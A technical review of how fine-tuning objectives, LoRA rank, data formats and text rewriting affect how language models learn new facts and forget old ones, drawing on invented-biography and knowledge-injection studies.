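# Fine-tuning language models on new facts: how the training objective shapes what is learned and what is damaged

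## What a training objective asks a model to learn

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text. Developers use it to teach the model a task or a style of answering, and sometimes to teach it new facts, such as events after its training data ended or the contents of a company's manuals. The usual alternative is to retrieve a relevant passage and put it in the prompt each time, but *Inject, Align, Recover* (Kou, Shi et al., 2026) notes that retrieval may be unavailable, or undesirable because of speed or privacy. Fine-tuning instead stores the facts in the model's weights, which also hold everything else the model can do. Afterwards, the model may be able to recite the new facts only in the wording of the training data, or it may be noticeably worse at arithmetic. Much of this depends on the training objective, which is the quantity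 that training minimises or maximises. The objective determines which tokens the model must produce, from what context, and how training scores its errors.

### Tokens, facts and the loss

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits, z, into probabilities:

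pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Pretraining, the long first stage, adjusts the model's weights over a huge collection of text to make each actual next token more probable. The model is not given a list of facts, but it learns to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because doing so lowers its prediction error.

Researchers usually divide a fact into a subject, a relation and an answer. *Novel-WD* (Méloux and Cerisara, 2024), which builds a dataset from recent additions to the public database Wikidata, gives the example of Frances Allen (subject), spouse (relation) and Jacob Schwartz (answer). Méloux and Cerisara count a fact as learned if the model can supply the answer from the subject and relation after training but could not do so before. In the invented sentence "Ilse Varnholt keeps the lighthouse at Trieste", the subject is Ilse Varnholt, the answer is Trieste, and the relation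 is everything in between. Counting each word as one token is simplest, though a real model would probably split "Varnholt" into several.

The loss for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Over a text of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the cross-entropy loss is an average:

L = − Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / Σₜ mₜ

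Here mₜ is 1 for tokens that count toward the loss and 0 for tokens that serve only as context. Document training, also called continued pretraining, sets every mₜ to 1. Question-answer fine-tuning, the usual form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), joins a question to its answer and sets mₜ to 0 for every token in the question. Kou and colleagues write out both losses, which differ only in this mask.

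The mask matters because it determines which words the model learns to predict. In document training, "Trieste" carries one seventh of the loss on the invented sentence. The rest goes to words such as "keeps" and "the", and to "Varnholt" after "Ilse", a surname that no user will need the model to guess. When the model is trained to answer "Where does Ilse Varnholt keep the lighthouse?", the whole loss falls on "Trieste", and the name serves only as a cue. However, question-answer pairs cover only the facts that somebody wrote a question about. Training on documents covers every fact in them, but as Kou and colleagues observe, it does not directly teach a model to answer questions.

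### How hard the loss pushes

Training lowers the loss by following its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The gradient reaches the weights by way of the logits, and there it takes a simple form. Call the correct token a. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, a study of how to edit single facts in a model, write the loss at one position as

−log pₐ = −zₐ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

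Differentiate this with respect to any logit zᵢ. The second term gives exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is just pᵢ. The first term gives −1 if i is the correct token and 0 otherwise. So

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

where y is the target: 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The gradient is the predicted probability minus the target. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, point out that the same expression holds when the target spreads its probability over several tokens.

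Suppose the model gives "Trieste" a probability of 0.001 before training. The loss is −log 0.001, or about 6.9 nats, and the gradient on the logit for "Trieste" is 0.001 − 1 = −0.999. Training moves against the gradient, so this logit gets an upward push of 0.999. Now suppose the model gives "at" a probability of 0.9 after "keeps the lighthouse". The loss there is about 0.11 and the push is 0.1, about a tenth of the push on the unfamiliar token.

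The gradients across the vocabulary sum to zero, so the tokens other than "Trieste" receive a combined downward push of 0.999, divided in proportion to their current probabilities. If the model gave "Hamburg" a probability of 0.3, "Hamburg" gets a downward push of 0.3. One step is rarely enough. To go from a probability of 0.001 to 0.9, the logit for "Trieste" must gain about 9.1 relative to the rest of the vocabulary, while the logit for "at" needs no such gain. The upward push on "Trieste" is 1 − p, so it shrinks as the token's probability p rises. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) identifies this factor as the reason confidently predicted tokens yield almost no gradient. The push never quite reaches zero, and Jeong and colleagues object that cross-entropy keeps rewarding a higher probability for the answer long after the answer is likely enough.

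The model computes these logits with weights it also uses for every other prediction, so a step that raises the probability of "Trieste" here can alter what the model writes about other people and other ports. *MixSD* (2026) hypothesizes that forgetting occurs because learning unlikely tokens forces weight changes in directions that disrupt earlier behaviour, whereas learning tokens the model already gives high probability requires very little change. The arithmetic above makes this plausible but does not prove it, because we cannot tell from the size of a push on the logits which weights will move or what else depends on them.

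Training on new facts cannot avoid improbable text entirely, because a new fact more or less has to be improbable to the model. A trainer can avoid the extra improbability that comes from an answer's phrasing and layout when a person or another system wrote it differently from how the model would have.

### KL divergence

Many remedies for forgetting try to keep the trained model close to its earlier self, and for that they need a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

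KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

It is zero when the distributions agree, and the order matters. Say that P gives two possible answers a probability of 0.5 each, while Q gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Then

KL(P‖Q) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61 nats

KL(Q‖P) = 0.99 log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats

If Q's second probability shrinks towards zero, the first figure grows without limit, but the second never exceeds log 2, about 0.69.

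Let P be the reference, such as the earlier model, and Q the model in training. The forward divergence, KL(P‖Q), heavily penalises the model for giving very low probability to anything that is possible under the reference. The reverse divergence, KL(Q‖P), penalises the model only modestly for concentrating on one of the reference's options. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, uses the common labels for these tendencies, mode-covering and mode-seeking respectively.

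Minimising cross-entropy also minimises a forward KL divergence. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) write the fine-tuning loss as KL(target‖model) plus the entropy of the target, which training cannot change. When only one token is correct, that entropy is zero, so the 6.9 nats for "Trieste" are also a KL divergence. They also show that reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the initial model amounts to minimising a reverse KL divergence.

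KL divergence can also measure damage. Jeong and colleagues taught Llama3-8B-Instruct 3,000 altered facts, then compared its predictions on unrelated prompts with those of the original model. The divergence at the answer was about 10.1 after training with LocFT-BF, an earlier fine-tuning method, and 1.1 after training with their own loss, which stops raising the answer's probability once it reaches a set level and adds KL penalties for changes elsewhere.

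### LoRA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the training objective the same but restricts which parameters training can change. It freezes a weight matrix W of size m × n, trains two thin matrices of sizes m × r and r × n, where r is the rank, and adds their product to W. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million entries, a rank of 16 means training about 131,000 parameters, less than one percent as many.

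Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026), in *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*, found that LoRA's reputed ability to preserve what a model already knows depends on the rank. They trained Qwen3-4B on 1,938 questions and answers about places in small cities, with codes in place of the real names, using a variant of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at lower precision. They then compared the checkpoints that came closest to 95 percent accuracy on reworded questions. At rank 8, the model reached only 79 percent accuracy but kept 97.5 percent of its average score on five general benchmarks. At rank 16, it reached 93 percent accuracy and kept 90 percent of its benchmark score. At rank 64, it reached 90 percent accuracy and kept only 39 percent of that score. Full fine-tuning gave results similar to rank 8, with 76 percent accuracy and 97 percent of the benchmark score kept. So a low rank preserves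 more of what the model knew partly because the model learns less.

But a high LoRA rank does not always damage the model. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Gemma model on documents, and the higher ranks did as well as full training, or slightly better, on questions about events both before and after the model's cutoff. The two experiments used different models and data as well as different objectives, so comparing them does not show why their results differed.

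### One sentence under five objectives

The table shows what different objectives require of a model when the fact to learn is "Ilse Varnholt keeps the lighthouse at Trieste".

| Objective | What the model has in front of it | What it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Document training | The sentence up to each point | The next word each time, including "Varnholt", "keeps" and finally "Trieste" |
| Question-answer fine-tuning | "Where does Ilse Varnholt keep the lighthouse?" | "Trieste" |
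| Masked reconstruction | "Ilse ____ keeps the ____ at Trieste" | The full sentence with the gaps filled |
| Context self-distillation | The question alone | What the same model answers with the sentence in its prompt |
| Reward for a correct answer | The question alone | Its own attempt, worth 1 if it is "Trieste" and 0 if not |

Only masked reconstruction requires the model to work back from Trieste to the keeper's name. In reward training, an answer that the model never samples never earns a reward, as *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) describes for GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. If the model has a 0.001 probability of answering "Trieste", a set of eight attempts at the question would include that answer less than 1% of the time.

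### Making sure that a fact is new

An experiment on learning new facts is of little use if the model already knew them, and this is hard to rule out with ordinary text. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) points out that real datasets rarely come with a record of the knowledge they contain, so old and new facts easily mix.

The most thorough solution is to invent the people, places or events. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, use biographies of fictitious people so they can specify exactly which facts the model has seen and guarantee that it has never seen the others. But invented examples tend to resemble one another, and a model can learn the features they share.

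Even with careful filtering of the questions, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) found in *FictionalQA* that a model's accuracy could rise on invented facts it had never seen. They had GPT-4o write documents about 100 made-up events, along with 7,500 questions, then discarded duplicates and any question GPT-4o could answer without the document, leaving 3,036. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on the documents for two thirds of the events, its accuracy on four-option questions about those events rose from 32 to 45 percent. On the events left out of training, it rose from 31 to 43 percent, so nearly all of the gain would have appeared without the particular facts. Some of the multiple-choice options were also easy to eliminate, which may have helped. An obvious safeguard is to include a control group of invented facts that the model is not trained on.

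Replacing names with bare codes reduces the clues to the right answer but does not remove them. Before any training, Zheng and colleagues' model still ranked the right answer above a wrong one of the same type about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Zheng and colleagues also concede that the codes have few of the connections to existing knowledge that a real new fact would have.

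Events after the training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends, are more natural but less certain to be new to the model. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked six models about events after their reported cutoffs, without supporting text, and the models answered 1.3 to 10.0 percent of the questions correctly. Méloux and Cerisara got 3.0 to 6.3 percent from an untrained model on their Wikidata facts. Lucky guesses or sensible inferences could explain some of these correct answers, and a new database entry can also record an old event, as the marriage of Frances Allen shows.

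Training cutoffs are often vague. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimates them from the point at which a model's answers about the news get abruptly worse. Claude Sonnet 4 had two such points, almost two years apart. For GPT-OSS-120B, the drop came nearly a year before the cutoff OpenAI had declared. That error is harmless here because it makes events after the declared date more likely to be new to the model. A stated cutoff that is too early is dangerous. Grok-4 gave its own cutoff as November 2023 but answered well on events until late 2024, so anyone who relied on that date would have counted a year of familiar news as unknown. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using the model's release date as the safe limit.

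A third approach is to take real but obscure facts and keep those that the model gets wrong. This gives the weakest guarantee that the facts are new to the model, because a wrong answer does not show that the fact is absent. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Leading models such as GPT-5 could reproduce 95 to 98 percent of them when the prompt supplied the original surrounding text, but failed to recall 25 to 33 percent when asked ordinary questions unless they reasoned first. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a model ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate but never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Fine-tuning on such a fact might only make it easier to recall, but the experimenter would record it as newly learned.

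### What to measure afterwards

The simplest test of whether a model has learned a fact is recall in the trained wording, where the model completes "Ilse Varnholt keeps the lighthouse at" with "Trieste". Another test asks for the same answer in new wording, such as "In which city is the lighthouse that Ilse Varnholt looks after?" A reverse question gives the answer and asks for the subject, as in "Who keeps the lighthouse at Trieste?" If a model succeeds in the trained direction but fails in reverse, the failure is called the reversal curse. A question may also require the model to combine the new fact with another one. To answer "In which country does Ilse Varnholt work?", the model must also use the old fact that Trieste is in Italy. A harder version would require it to combine two new facts.

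A model can learn to answer the trained prompts without reliably answering rephrased ones or keeping its other abilities. In the experiment by Jeong and colleagues, Llama3-8B-Instruct fine-tuned with LocFT-BF scored 99.8 percent on the trained prompts and 55.8 percent on rephrased ones. It kept its earlier predictions on unrelated prompts only 1.9 percent of the time, and its average on a set of general tasks fell from 62.1 to 41.9. Even the high scores may overstate what it learned, because the test supplied the correct earlier tokens of each answer as the model predicted the next one.

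Measuring how much a model forgets requires a separate test set of facts it already knew. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses three groups of facts, sorted by how well the model knew them before fine-tuning. Known facts in the training data test whether the model has learned the question format, and unknown facts test whether it has learned new information. Known facts left out of the training data test forgetting. If accuracy drops on this last group, the model may have lost the facts or only its access to them, a distinction that Palit and colleagues insist on.

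General abilities, such as writing code or following instructions, are a separate matter, and a single benchmark is a poor guide to them. When Zheng and colleagues raised the LoRA rank, scores fell on four of their five tests, the ones for code, instruction following, general knowledge and reasoning. Scores on the fifth, TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, stayed comparatively stable.

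## Invented biographies and documents: when a memorised text can answer a question

A language model can recite a text word for word and still be unable to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, treat these as separate abilities. A model has stored a fact if it can complete the training sentence that states it. It can extract the fact if it can also use it to answer a question, without having trained on any question about that subject. Their experiments with invented biographies produced models that had stored almost all the facts but could extract almost none of them. Much of the later work on new facts builds on or disputes that result.

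### One biography or five

Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people. Each had a unique full name and a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. A sixth attribute, the city of work, was the city of the employer's headquarters. A program then wrote a biography of each person with one sentence per attribute, picking each sentence from about 50 templates. The first sentence contained the name, as in "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996," and the other five used a pronoun.

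They trained small models from scratch on only these biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on similar questions about the other half. With one biography per person, the models correctly predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies more than 99 percent of the time. After full fine-tuning, they answered nearly all the training questions correctly, but only 9.7 percent of the test questions. A model with 682 million parameters, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed on the test questions. LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place, helped only slightly, so the models had probably not just forgotten the biographies during fine-tuning.

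Changing the biographies made far more difference than changing the model.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about people in the test half |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

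Adding a French translation also helped, raising accuracy to about 40 percent.

### Where the fact is attached

Shuffling the sentences helped more than rewording them, probably because a fixed order lets the model minimise the training loss without connecting every fact to the person's name. In the fixed order, the employer comes after the name, birth date, birth city, university and major. With 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, there are about 13 million combinations for 100,000 people, so the date and city alone identify almost everyone. The model can predict the employer perfectly by learning that whoever was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996 works at Meta, but that doesn't help it answer a question that supplies only the name. If the order varies between biographies, the employer sometimes comes straight after the name, which is then the only cue the model can use.

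Allen-Zhu and Li tested this account with probes. A probe is a simple classifier, here almost linear, that predicts an attribute from the internal activations of a frozen model. In the model trained on single biographies, the probe identified the right employer at most about 2 percent of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to almost 100 percent. In the model trained on five shuffled and reworded biographies, its accuracy was almost 100 percent before the text had mentioned any attribute. A second probe, applied to a name with no biography around it, was accurate for models trained on the datasets that led to good answers. The exceptions also fit this account. Models trained on single biographies still correctly answered 33 percent of questions about birth dates, the one attribute that always directly followed the name. The city of work was generally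 the hardest attribute to extract, because a model could attach it to the employer instead of the person.

Masked reconstruction did not remove the problem, even though it lets a model use the words on both sides of a gap. A model trained this way could answer questions about birth dates and majors but did poorly on most other attributes. It had learned to restore a hidden word from the word closest to it, such as "Bellevue" from the state abbreviation "WA", and again could do so largely without the person's name.

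The models in these experiments were trained only on biographies, and two further results suggest that a model trained on broader data would do better. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, called celebrities, with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, although the text about them had not changed. The model had apparently learned from the celebrity biographies to attach attributes to names in general. General text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. In the other experiment, they mixed questions about half of the people into the training data from the start, and the model then correctly answered 86.6 percent of questions about the other half, with only one biography per person.

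Commercial and open-weight models have been trained on varied descriptions of many people and on plenty of questions with answers. They should therefore already tend to store new facts in a form that questions can retrieve, as the model trained on varied celebrity biographies did. Allen-Zhu and Li nevertheless advised developers to rewrite important texts during pretraining, because waiting until fine-tuning would often be too late.

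### Invented documents in pretrained models

Later experiments show that a pretrained model can still learn new facts through fine-tuning, though it may learn them in a limited form. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024), Zhang, Li and Wu fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 40 invented facts about countries, their capitals and the animals those cities are famous for, stating each fact in ten ways. The model then answered every simple question correctly, but only 58.2 percent of questions that came with a list of options. It also gave the capital's name about the same probability after "is not" as after "is". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly learned which words occur together.

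Zhang and colleagues got a better result from text that never puts the two names side by side. One such passage gives each of several cities a colour and then states the colour of the capital, so the reader has to work out which city is the capital. After training on these passages, the same model scored 98.8 percent on the multiple-choice questions. Resetting layers to their original values showed that simple recall depended on changes to the middle layers after training on the plain statements, but on changes to the lowest third of layers after training on the indirect passages. The experiment used only forty facts, but it shows that a model can answer simple questions perfectly even when it has learned the facts only narrowly.

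Kirchenbauer and colleagues described their made-up events in documents closer to ordinary web text. They first had GPT-4o write a short premise for each event, including unusual words and a year in the prompt to keep the premises distinct. GPT-4o then expanded each premise into a fact sheet, a structured outline of the people, places and details. From the sheet it wrote documents in five styles: news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts.

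Each training batch was 5 percent invented text and 95 percent real web text. When the invented share was 50 or 100 percent, the models memorised the documents verbatim with no visible period of wider learning. At 5 percent, the loss fell for a while on related documents that the models had not trained on, as well as on the training documents. Later the models began to overfit, and the loss on the unseen documents rose again. Training on documents alone also made the right answers to questions more probable, and multiple-choice accuracy improved more in larger models.

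Models trained on the fact sheets nearly memorised them, with training loss falling almost to zero. Yet they gained less on the questions than models trained on any set of documents. Leaving one style of document, such as news articles, out of training did little harm as long as the other styles covered the same events. Kirchenbauer and colleagues infer that the conditions for memorising a text verbatim may differ from those for learning its facts.

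Format, variety and repetition all changed together in this comparison, so the effect of format is hard to isolate. There were far fewer fact sheets than documents, and since invented text always filled 5 percent of the batch, each sheet appeared many more times in training. As described earlier, accuracy on this dataset also rose almost as much for events left out of training as for those included. A ranking of formats on these questions may therefore partly reflect how well each one teaches a model what the answers tend to look like.

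### Memorising first and adding the meaning later

Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) show in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* that drilling a model on one fixed sentence can be worthwhile, even though a model can memorise a text without being able to use the facts in it. They invented 100 pairs of names for each of five relations, such as a person and their mother. They first trained a model on strings like "Gene Finley X Cody Ross", where X stands for a meaningless new token shared by all pairs in a relation. They then trained it on a few of the same pairs in ordinary language, as in "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

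After 20 passes through the strings, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 36 percent of ordinary questions correctly. Wu and colleagues then trained it for one pass on 50 of the pairs in each relation, always with the same wording of the question. Accuracy on ten new wordings rose to 76 percent, or 93 percent when the second stage used two wordings. The model had learned what X meant from half of the pairs and could apply it to the others. The second stage was entirely in English, but the model could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, with more confidence in German and Spanish. It did poorly on unrelated questions about the same people, so it was not simply giving the memorised partner whenever it saw a name.

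More passes in the first stage raised accuracy on new wordings. For the relation between books and authors, accuracy after the second stage was 35 percent with three passes, 89 percent with six, and 98 percent with ten. With ten passes, accuracy still reached 75 percent when the second stage used only one example, repeated eight times.

This seems to contradict the biography results, where 1,350 repetitions achieved nothing. The difference may lie in what precedes the answer. In "Gene Finley X Cody Ross", only the name and the token come before it, so the model has to attach the answer to the name. In a biography, the model can use four other attributes to predict the answer. On this reading, repetition is harmful only when the text lets the model predict the answer from something a question will not contain. Wu and colleagues found that the token matters. Memorising pairs of names without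 it did not lead to wider use, and when the first stage used a meaningful sentence instead, training on a second wording considerably altered how the model handled the first.

The accuracy measure is lenient, because the answer only has to appear somewhere in the 50 tokens that the model generates. In one test, the average probability of giving the right answer immediately rose from 0.18 to 0.79 for the wording used in the second stage, but only from 0 to 0.17 for new wordings. The two-stage method has the greatest accuracy advantage when examples are scarce. With one wording, it was far more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on the full questions. With ten, both reached about 90 percent, but the two-stage method used half as many training tokens.

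Further training can change the meaning a model attaches to pairs it has already memorised. Once a model had memorised 100 mother-child pairs, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 50 of them with a sentence saying that one person was abusing the other. The model extended the accusation to the remaining 50 pairs, while still answering the original questions correctly. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had listed the forgetting of older knowledge as an open question in an earlier version of their work. The later version reports that accuracy on unrelated facts held up, though training did affect what the model knew about the five relations it was trained on.

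### Which format teaches best

Real facts seldom come as neat pairs, so a trainer usually has to decide whether to use documents as they are or turn them into exercises. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) first fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro to write in ten tones, such as sarcastic or melancholic, and another model matched the responses to the right tones 96.3 percent of the time. But when they trained Gemini on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, after its cutoff, it correctly answered only 11 percent of questions about them.

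People often explain such a gap by saying fine-tuning is good for style and bad for knowledge. Zhao and colleagues tried to find out what that difference consists of. They fine-tuned nearly 700 Gemini models, varying one feature at a time and giving each fact about 10,000 characters of training text regardless of format. They kept only the test items that Gemini answered correctly five times out of five when the information was in its prompt.

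How well the models learned depended heavily on the amount of information, and little on whether the facts concerned a real entity, an invented one or a character for the model to play. A tone takes perhaps five bits to specify, whereas the articles contained hundreds of facts. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even with proportionally more training text. Numbers were harder to learn than names or categories. The models usually got the order of magnitude right but the figure wrong. For example, one gave 912 donors instead of 578. The models also did poorly whenever they had to use a fact in the middle of a longer piece of reasoning.

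The training format also mattered. Models generally did best when the test resembled their training data, but models trained on question-and-answer data did better than models trained on articles even at filling gaps in articles, while training on articles gave no such advantage on questions. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a model trained on a long document has trouble reaching a fact in the middle without starting from the beginning. This would resemble the problem with single biographies, where the cue for a fact was the preceding text. This difficulty does not fully explain why training on articles prepared models poorly for a test made of articles.

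Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, compared four kinds of training exercise on the same 126 facts about events in 2024. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash and four models with about three or four billion parameters each. The direct test questions asked for each fact but shared no words with the training question except essential names. The broader questions, which they developed from questions by human participants, required the model to apply the fact. The table gives the five models' mean scores.

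| Exercise | What the prompt contains | Direct questions | Broader questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | A question, without the answer | 53% | 24% |
| Fill in the blank | The fact with its key detail missing | 34% | 15% |
| Text to JSON, a structured data format | The whole fact | 20% | 16% |
| Translation from French to English | The whole fact, in French | 16% | 12% |

In their summary, Jan and colleagues give a slightly lower figure for question answering, 48 percent. Most of the models scored 5 to 10 percent before training, so translating the facts taught them very little. Larger models learned more from every exercise, but the ranking of the exercises stayed much the same. With question answering, Qwen2.5 scored 38 percent at 1.5 billion parameters and 72 percent at 72 billion.

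They attribute the differences to how deeply each exercise makes a model engage with the content. There is a simpler explanation in the second column of the table. A model translating a sentence can produce every word of the output from the text in front of it, without storing anything. A model filling in a blank has to supply the missing detail from its weights, but it has the rest of the sentence as a cue, including words that a later question may leave out. A model trained on questions gets roughly the same cues in training as it will in the test.

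Question answering also had an unfair advantage on the direct test, which was a reworded version of the exercise. The broader questions reduce that advantage, and question answering led the next best exercise by only about 9 points on them, compared with 19 on the direct test. Zhao and colleagues' result on articles is better evidence that the benefit of questions goes beyond practice for the test.

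### How many versions of a text

Writing good questions about every fact in a document takes work, and a trainer may not know what users will ask. The trainer can instead have a language model rewrite the source many times, which applies the lesson of the five biographies to ordinary text. Recent experiments have extended this approach considerably.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let a model write its own training text. Their method, SEAL, prompts the model to list implications of a passage and then fine-tunes it on the list with LoRA. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. SEAL samples several lists for each passage, finds the one that led to the best answers, and trains the model to write more lists like it. On passages from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia text, accuracy without the passage rose from 33.5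 to 47.0 percent. The model's own lists became more useful than text written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that generating more text could replace this elaborate selection. They had Qwen2.5-7B rewrite 200 SQuAD passages using seven fixed prompts, including requests for implications and for a discussion between two readers, then trained the same model on the results. Before training, it answered 31.3 percent of the 974 questions correctly. Training on five generated texts per passage, the number SEAL used, raised this to 58.2 percent, and 27 texts raised it to 70.7 percent. With 3,200 texts per passage, or 120 million tokens in all, accuracy reached 91.3 percent, almost exactly what the model had scored before this training with the passage in its prompt. That was about 4,000 times as much text as the source contained, though 22 million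 tokens were enough for 87.7 percent.

At 120 million tokens, text from SEAL brought the model to only 74.2 percent, compared with 86.9 percent for simple paraphrases and 89.6 percent for generated questions. Tang and colleagues found that SEAL's outputs had become highly repetitive, presumably because it kept reinforcing whatever had worked before. The large advantage that questions had over paraphrases in smaller experiments shrank to under three points once the model had enough rewritten text. When Tang and colleagues used one prompt at a time, with 22 million tokens each, the prompts for key concepts and a mind map gave the lowest scores, 78.9 and 81.9 percent. Together with the fact sheets and the JSON exercise, this suggests that condensed, orderly notes are a poor way to teach facts to a language model.

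SQuAD passages are short, and the answers to their questions are phrases from the text. Longer documents can remain harder to learn even when a model trains on a large amount of text generated from them. Training Llama 3 8B on 455 million tokens of text rewritten from 265 documents of about 5,000 tokens each raised its accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 39.3 to 57.0 percent.

In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on 117 news articles from after its cutoff, with between 1 and 40 rewritten versions of each, a more practical number than thousands for a document such as a company manual. Training on the articles alone helped only a little, but accuracy on 468 questions rose steadily as they added versions. A mixture of four prompts, which asked for a simple text, an encyclopedic one, a terse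 one and a set of questions, worked better than repeated paraphrasing. The mixture's best score was within a few points of Llama 2's score with the right article in its prompt.

Models again learned more from generated questions than from the other rewritten texts, but Abonizio and colleagues are wary of this result because GPT-4o wrote the test questions and may have asked about the same details when it also wrote the training questions. Removing the generated questions hurt performance much less when Llama 2 had written them. Plain paraphrases worked about equally well whichever model wrote them, so a trainer does not need a stronger model to produce them.

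Abonizio and colleagues also tracked the average score on seven tests of reading and common sense. A small amount of training raised the average, perhaps because brief practice at predicting ordinary text suits the way these tests score a chat model. The average then tended to fall as the number of versions grew. It did not clearly decline with plain paraphrases, but these also produced the least text, so it is unclear whether paraphrasing does less damage or the model simply trained on less text.

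## Known and unknown questions: why new answers damage old ones

Teaching a model new facts can make it answer old questions wrongly. For example, a model trained on the locations of obscure villages may start to give wrong locations for well-known cities. Several researchers suspected something like this before anyone measured it, reasoning that a model trained to give answers it has no basis for will learn to make answers up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, and much later work uses their method of sorting facts by how well a model knows them.

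### Grading what a model knows

Gekhman and colleagues used real facts from EntityQuestions, a set of questions generated from Wikidata, such as "Where is Paris located?" One wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact, so they asked each question many times. Their method, SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), uses ten different prompts, each with four worked examples of the same kind of question. For each prompt, they collected one greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They used these 170 answers to assign the fact to one of four grades.

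| Grade | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Not considered | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Not considered | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
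| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

An answer counts as right only if it matches the reference exactly. This is strict, but when Gekhman and colleagues read 100 of the rejected answers, 90 really were wrong. The Unknown grade also seemed reliable, because the model never got more than 3.2 percent of the Unknown test questions right, whatever they trained it on.

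They decided against using invented facts. Facts about invented people leave out the most common case, in which a model has heard of a person but does not know something about them, such as where they were born. Giving a real person a false birthplace may overwrite an old fact instead of adding a new one.

### Slow learning and late damage

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on 6,142 question-answer pairs, varying the share of Unknown facts from none to all. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining.

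The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the others. Accuracy on a separate development set peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts but only a few of the Unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the Unknown facts from the data hardly changed test accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the facts in the data, but its test accuracy had fallen. The drop was larger when Unknown facts made up a larger share of the data. Without Unknown facts, the extra passes lowered test accuracy very little.

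Gekhman and colleagues summarised all the runs with a linear formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K/N − 8.3 × U/N

N is the number of training examples, and K and U are the numbers of known and Unknown examples that the model currently answers correctly. The formula accounts for 86 percent of the variation in test accuracy. For a half-and-half mixture, it implies that learning all the known examples adds about 3.7 points and learning all the Unknown ones subtracts about 4.2. In the run with that mixture, accuracy also fell 4.2 points, from 43.0 percent at the best stopping point to 38.8 percent after 50 passes. The formula alone cannot show that learning the Unknown facts caused the drop, because the model learned them late, when other things had changed too. The runs without Unknown facts are better evidence of the cause.

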